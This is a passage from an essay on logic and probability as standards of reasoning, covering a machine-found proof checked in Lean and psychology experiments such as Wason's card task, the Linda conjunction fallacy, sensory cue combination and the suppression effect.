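In mathematics, the contributions of logic and probability are easy to separate. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a formal version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps.

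The network that looks for a proof doesn't have to reason by deduction. It can guess, use partly relevant results and be wrong most of the time, because Lean rejects invalid steps. Lean checks the steps but doesn't choose which ones to try. This arrangement is good engineering because finding a proof is usually far harder than checking one. It also answers a question about norms that remains open for the robots, since whether the theorem follows from the axioms depends only on the proof, even if the network found it by chance.

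Without a proof, the network's past successes might still have justified being 95% sure of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Hardy might have been of one of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, but any result that relied on the conjecture would have been subject to the remaining doubt. The proof leaves only smaller doubts, such as whether Lean has a bug and whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture. People have to judge the second for themselves, but they can do so by reading a few definitions instead of the whole proof.

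Engineers can only partly copy this arrangement in a robot. In Platzer's vehicle, too, a learning program chooses actions and a verified monitor checks them. But the monitor relies on measured distances and an assumed braking strength, whereas Lean checks a proof against axioms that define the problem.

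## How people reason with uncertain premises

People are embodied agents too, and psychologists have studied human reasoning far more closely than any robot's. People's mistakes help to show how closely agents with bodies and limited time can follow logic or probability, though they don't refute either one as a standard.

### Four cards

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. Which cards should you turn over to find out whether every card with an A has a 2 on the other side?

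The logical answer is A and 7. Only a card that combines an A with a number other than 2 can break the rule, so it doesn't matter what is behind the 2. In early experiments with 128 people, 46% chose the equivalent of A and 2, 33% chose only A, and just 4% chose A and 7. Wason thought people were looking for cards that would confirm the rule.

Oaksford and Chater (2009), in *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, defend the usual choice. They suggest that people treat the rule as a claim about the world that may have exceptions, such as "if a bird is a swan, it is white". In one of their examples, 20% of birds are swans and 30% are white. A person compares two hypotheses, that 90% of swans are white and that only 30% are, the same as for birds in general. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, which is one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. If she checks a swan and it is white,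 her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.75, and her uncertainty falls by 0.19 bits. If it isn't white, her credence falls to 0.125 and her uncertainty falls by 0.46 bits. Given her initial credences, the probability that the swan is white is 0.6, so she can expect checking it to reduce her uncertainty by 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.30 bits.

The same calculation for the other cards ranks them in the order in which people prefer them. The last column gives the percentages Oaksford and Chater found in 1994 when they pooled earlier experiments.

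| Card | Equivalent bird | Expected gain (bits) | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a swan | 0.30 | 89% |
| 2 | a white bird | 0.12 | 62% |
| 7 | a bird that isn't white | 0.06 | 25% |
| K | a bird that isn't a swan | 0.02 | 16% |

A bird that isn't white could refute the rule that all swans are white, but it almost certainly isn't a swan, so she usually learns very little by checking it. This depends on swans and white birds both being rare. If 70% of birds were swans and 80% were white, the bird that isn't white would be the most informative of the four to check.

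The main criticism is that this analysis addresses a different question from the one Wason asked. According to *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Wason's instructions were to judge whether the rule was correct for the four cards on the table. How rare anything is elsewhere makes no difference to those four cards. Oaksford and Chater can reply that people bring everyday habits to the laboratory, and that most everyday rules concern more than four things. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence that people's choices depend on rarity, and the evidence is mixed. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues varied the probabilities and found no effect on people's choices. Oaksford and Chater attribute this to weak manipulations, and report that the effect appeared with the same materials when people could observe the frequencies.

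People do much better when the rule is about conduct. Asked to enforce "if you enter the country, you must have a cholera inoculation", most check the people who are entering and those without an inoculation, as logic requires. Oaksford and Chater explain this with utilities, since an inspector gains only by catching a violator.

### Arguments with uncertain premises

Traditional experiments on deduction tell people to assume the premises and decide what must follow. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, instead asked 46 Canadian students how probable they thought the premises and conclusions were. The study used 48 conditional statements about Canada's next ten years, for example that if more people use sunscreen, there will be fewer cases of skin cancer. Half the students rated the statements in separate lists, and the other half saw them arranged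 as arguments, with the premises above the conclusion.

The first test was whether students gave each conclusion at least the minimum probability set by the uncertainty-sum theorem. They did so 87% of the time when they saw whole arguments and 82% of the time when they didn't. These averages include two invalid forms of argument, for which the axioms set no such minimum.

The second test was whether the students' probabilities were coherent, taking the probability of "if A then B" to be the conditional probability of B given A. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a researcher will submit her paper to a certain journal, and a 0.8 chance that it will be accepted if she does. Otherwise she will send it to a journal you know nothing about. To be coherent, the probability you give to the paper being accepted must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. The probabilities the students gave to conclusions fell within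 the coherent range 62% of the time when they worked with whole arguments and 51% of the time when they did not.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the permitted ranges are often wide enough for random answers to fall within them. After Evans and colleagues subtracted the rate expected from random answers, students who saw whole arguments were only nine percentage points above chance on either test, and the others were about two points above. Students did well at inferring B from A and "if A then B", but were below chance on coherence when inferring "not A" from "not B" and the same conditional. They also had trouble with negation itself, giving events an average probability of 0.52 and their negations 0.39, when the two should sum to 1.

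Laying out the argument doesn't always make people's answers more coherent. In *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015) tested 871 people online with simpler arguments, such as inferring "A or B" from A. Participants gave coherent answers more often than chance would predict, but no more often when they saw the statements laid out as arguments.

### Linda the bank teller

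The best-known failure of coherence is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

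Researchers tried hard to eliminate the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. When students chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, 56% still made the error. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it when they rated each statement on a scale. Physicians made it too, despite their medical expertise, when they ranked possible symptoms of patients with conditions such as a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% judged an unusual symptom together with a typical one more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

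Another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. Any series of rolls that contains green-red-green-red-red-red also contains red-green-red-red-red, so the shorter sequence is the better bet. But 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, which has a higher share of green and looks more typical of the die. People may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist, but that interpretation can't explain this result. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people judge probability by resemblance.

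People also make the Linda error when asked to make the deduction explicitly. Cruz and colleagues asked some members of a group of 48 French students to infer "Linda is a banker" from "Linda is a feminist and a banker", and these students still tended to judge the conclusion less probable than the premise.

People also commit the conjunction fallacy without a misleading character sketch. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used judgments that 553 Americans had made before the 2020 presidential election about which states Trump and Biden would win. Of the Americans' judgments about two results together, 58.5% contained a conjunction fallacy. Their probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 0.25 on average. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, answered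 the same questions and committed the fallacy in 18.8% of cases. Its probabilities for the two candidates almost always added up to 1, but it had an advantage here because its input included its recent answers. The comparison suggests that an agent can make these errors less often than people do, but it doesn't show whose forecasts were better.

### Seeing, touching and sampling

People come much closer to Bayesian reasoning when they use their senses. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by both looking at it and touching it. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most precise average weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Suppose you judge the height to be 50 millimetres by sight, with a typical error of 2, and 56 by touch, with a typical error of 4. Vision then gets four times the weight of touch, and the best estimate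 is 51.2. If the visual error doubles, the weights become equal and the estimate moves to 53. When Ernst and Banks added noise to the visual display, people relied more on touch, by about the amount this rule predicts.

People show a similar pattern when they move. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target while a display shifted the apparent position of their finger by an amount that varied around an average. People learned the average shift and relied on it more when their view of the finger was blurred, much as Bayes' rule gives a prior more weight when the evidence is weak. Rescorla notes in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that Bayesian theory began as an account of how people should reason, and that scientists now use it to describe how perception, movement and navigation actually work.

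It seems odd that the same brain weighs evidence from its senses so well but fails the Linda problem. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater propose that the brain draws samples, which are remembered or imagined cases, and bases its judgments on what happens in them, without calculating probabilities at all. Sanborn (2025) restates the idea in *Bayesian Brains Without Probabilities*.

If someone at a fair asks how likely you are to knock a coconut off its stand, you might imagine a few throws and count the successes. Counting alone gives extreme answers, because one imagined success in one throw would mean a probability of 1. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, therefore suggest that people moderate the count using a general prior. If N is the number of samples and β is a positive number that represents the prior, then

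estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β).

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. This is usually more accurate than 1, but it makes the estimates incoherent. Suppose the imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off. The estimates are then 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks it off, and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

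The same formula can produce conjunction fallacies if people draw fewer samples for "A and B" because it takes more effort to check. Suppose A has a true probability of 0.05 and "A and B" has 0.04. With ten samples for A and four for the conjunction, the average estimates are 0.125 and 0.19, so the conjunction wrongly appears more likely. People may also act on a single sample, which would explain why those who learn that one of two answers is correct 70% of the time often choose it only about 70% of the time, as the robot night watchman did with its commands.

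Fintan Costello and Paul Watts propose a rival account in which people simply count their samples but sometimes misremember them. It makes the same average predictions for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, so those averages can't show that people use a prior. Zhu and colleagues report that their model better predicts average judgments of conditional probability. Under either account, an agent could approximate Bayesian reasoning and still give incoherent answers whenever someone asks for a number.

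### Taking back a valid conclusion

In 1989 Ruth Byrne gave people two premises: if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to write. About 96% concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% did. The argument is still valid with the added premise, but many people no longer draw its conclusion. Psychologists call this the suppression effect.

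Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explained this suppression in 2005 with logic programming, a relative of default logic. They read the first statement as "if she has an essay to write, and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late". Reasoners assume that nothing is abnormal unless they have information about a possible obstacle, so at first they conclude that she will study late. The added statement implies that a closed library would be abnormal. Reasoners don't know whether the library is open, so they withhold the conclusion. A different addition, "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late", supplies another reason to study rather than an obstacle, and in Byrne's experiment it did not suppress the conclusion.

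A Bayesian can instead say that mentioning the library lowers people's credence in the first conditional. This explains the direction of the change and, unlike the logic program, allows for degrees. But the logic program specifies how the added statement becomes an exception, while the Bayesian account relies on background knowledge for that.

In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda (2025) let people answer in their own words. They gave 20 people premises such as "if a person receives a call, then their phone will ring" and "a person receives a call", and asked whether the phone rings. About 30% of the answers expressed certainty, 42% named an exception, such as the phone being on silent, and 28% used words like "probably" without naming an exception. A second experiment with 37 people left out the conditional and had similar results. Only two participants gave a number.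 The researchers suspect that rating scales, which most earlier studies used, make people's reasoning look more probabilistic than it is.

This is good evidence that people think of exceptions without prompting, but weaker evidence that they don't reason with degrees of belief. Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda counted answers that said "probably" and also named an exception as reasoning by exceptions. In the first experiment, the share of certain answers also depended on how probable other people had rated the conditional, falling from 45% for highly probable conditionals to 14% for less probable ones. Someone who says that the phone might be on silent gives a reason for doubt, but may still have a view about how likely that is.

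### From what people do to what they should do

Oaksford and Chater choose between logic and probability by asking which theory, combined with plausible goals and facts about the environment, best predicts people's answers. This is a sensible way to find out how people reason, but it can't show that they ought to reason that way. With enough freedom to choose the goals, a theorist can describe almost any behaviour as the best way to achieve some goal.

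The experiments are more useful for judging what a standard can reasonably require. People can make a few related credences fit together, especially with some training, so the axioms are not out of reach on that scale. The experiments give no evidence that anyone could do this for all their beliefs, and the complexity results make it very unlikely. The sensory experiments also show that an agent can get much of the benefit of Bayes' rule without being able to state any probabilities.

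People's reactions to correction can also help show whether they made a mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the conjunction fallacy with a group of physicians who had committed it, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. This reaction fits Lindley's test of whether you would feel foolish if someone caught you. Someone who doubts that the student will study late, because the library may be closed, has no reason to feel embarrassed. But such reactions are an unreliable guide too. When 58 students read one argument for the correct answer about Linda and another based on her resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing.

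Accuracy is a better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Earlier studies had generally found no link between coherence and accuracy, but *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports one. The link can only be partial, since perfectly coherent credences can still be far from the truth.
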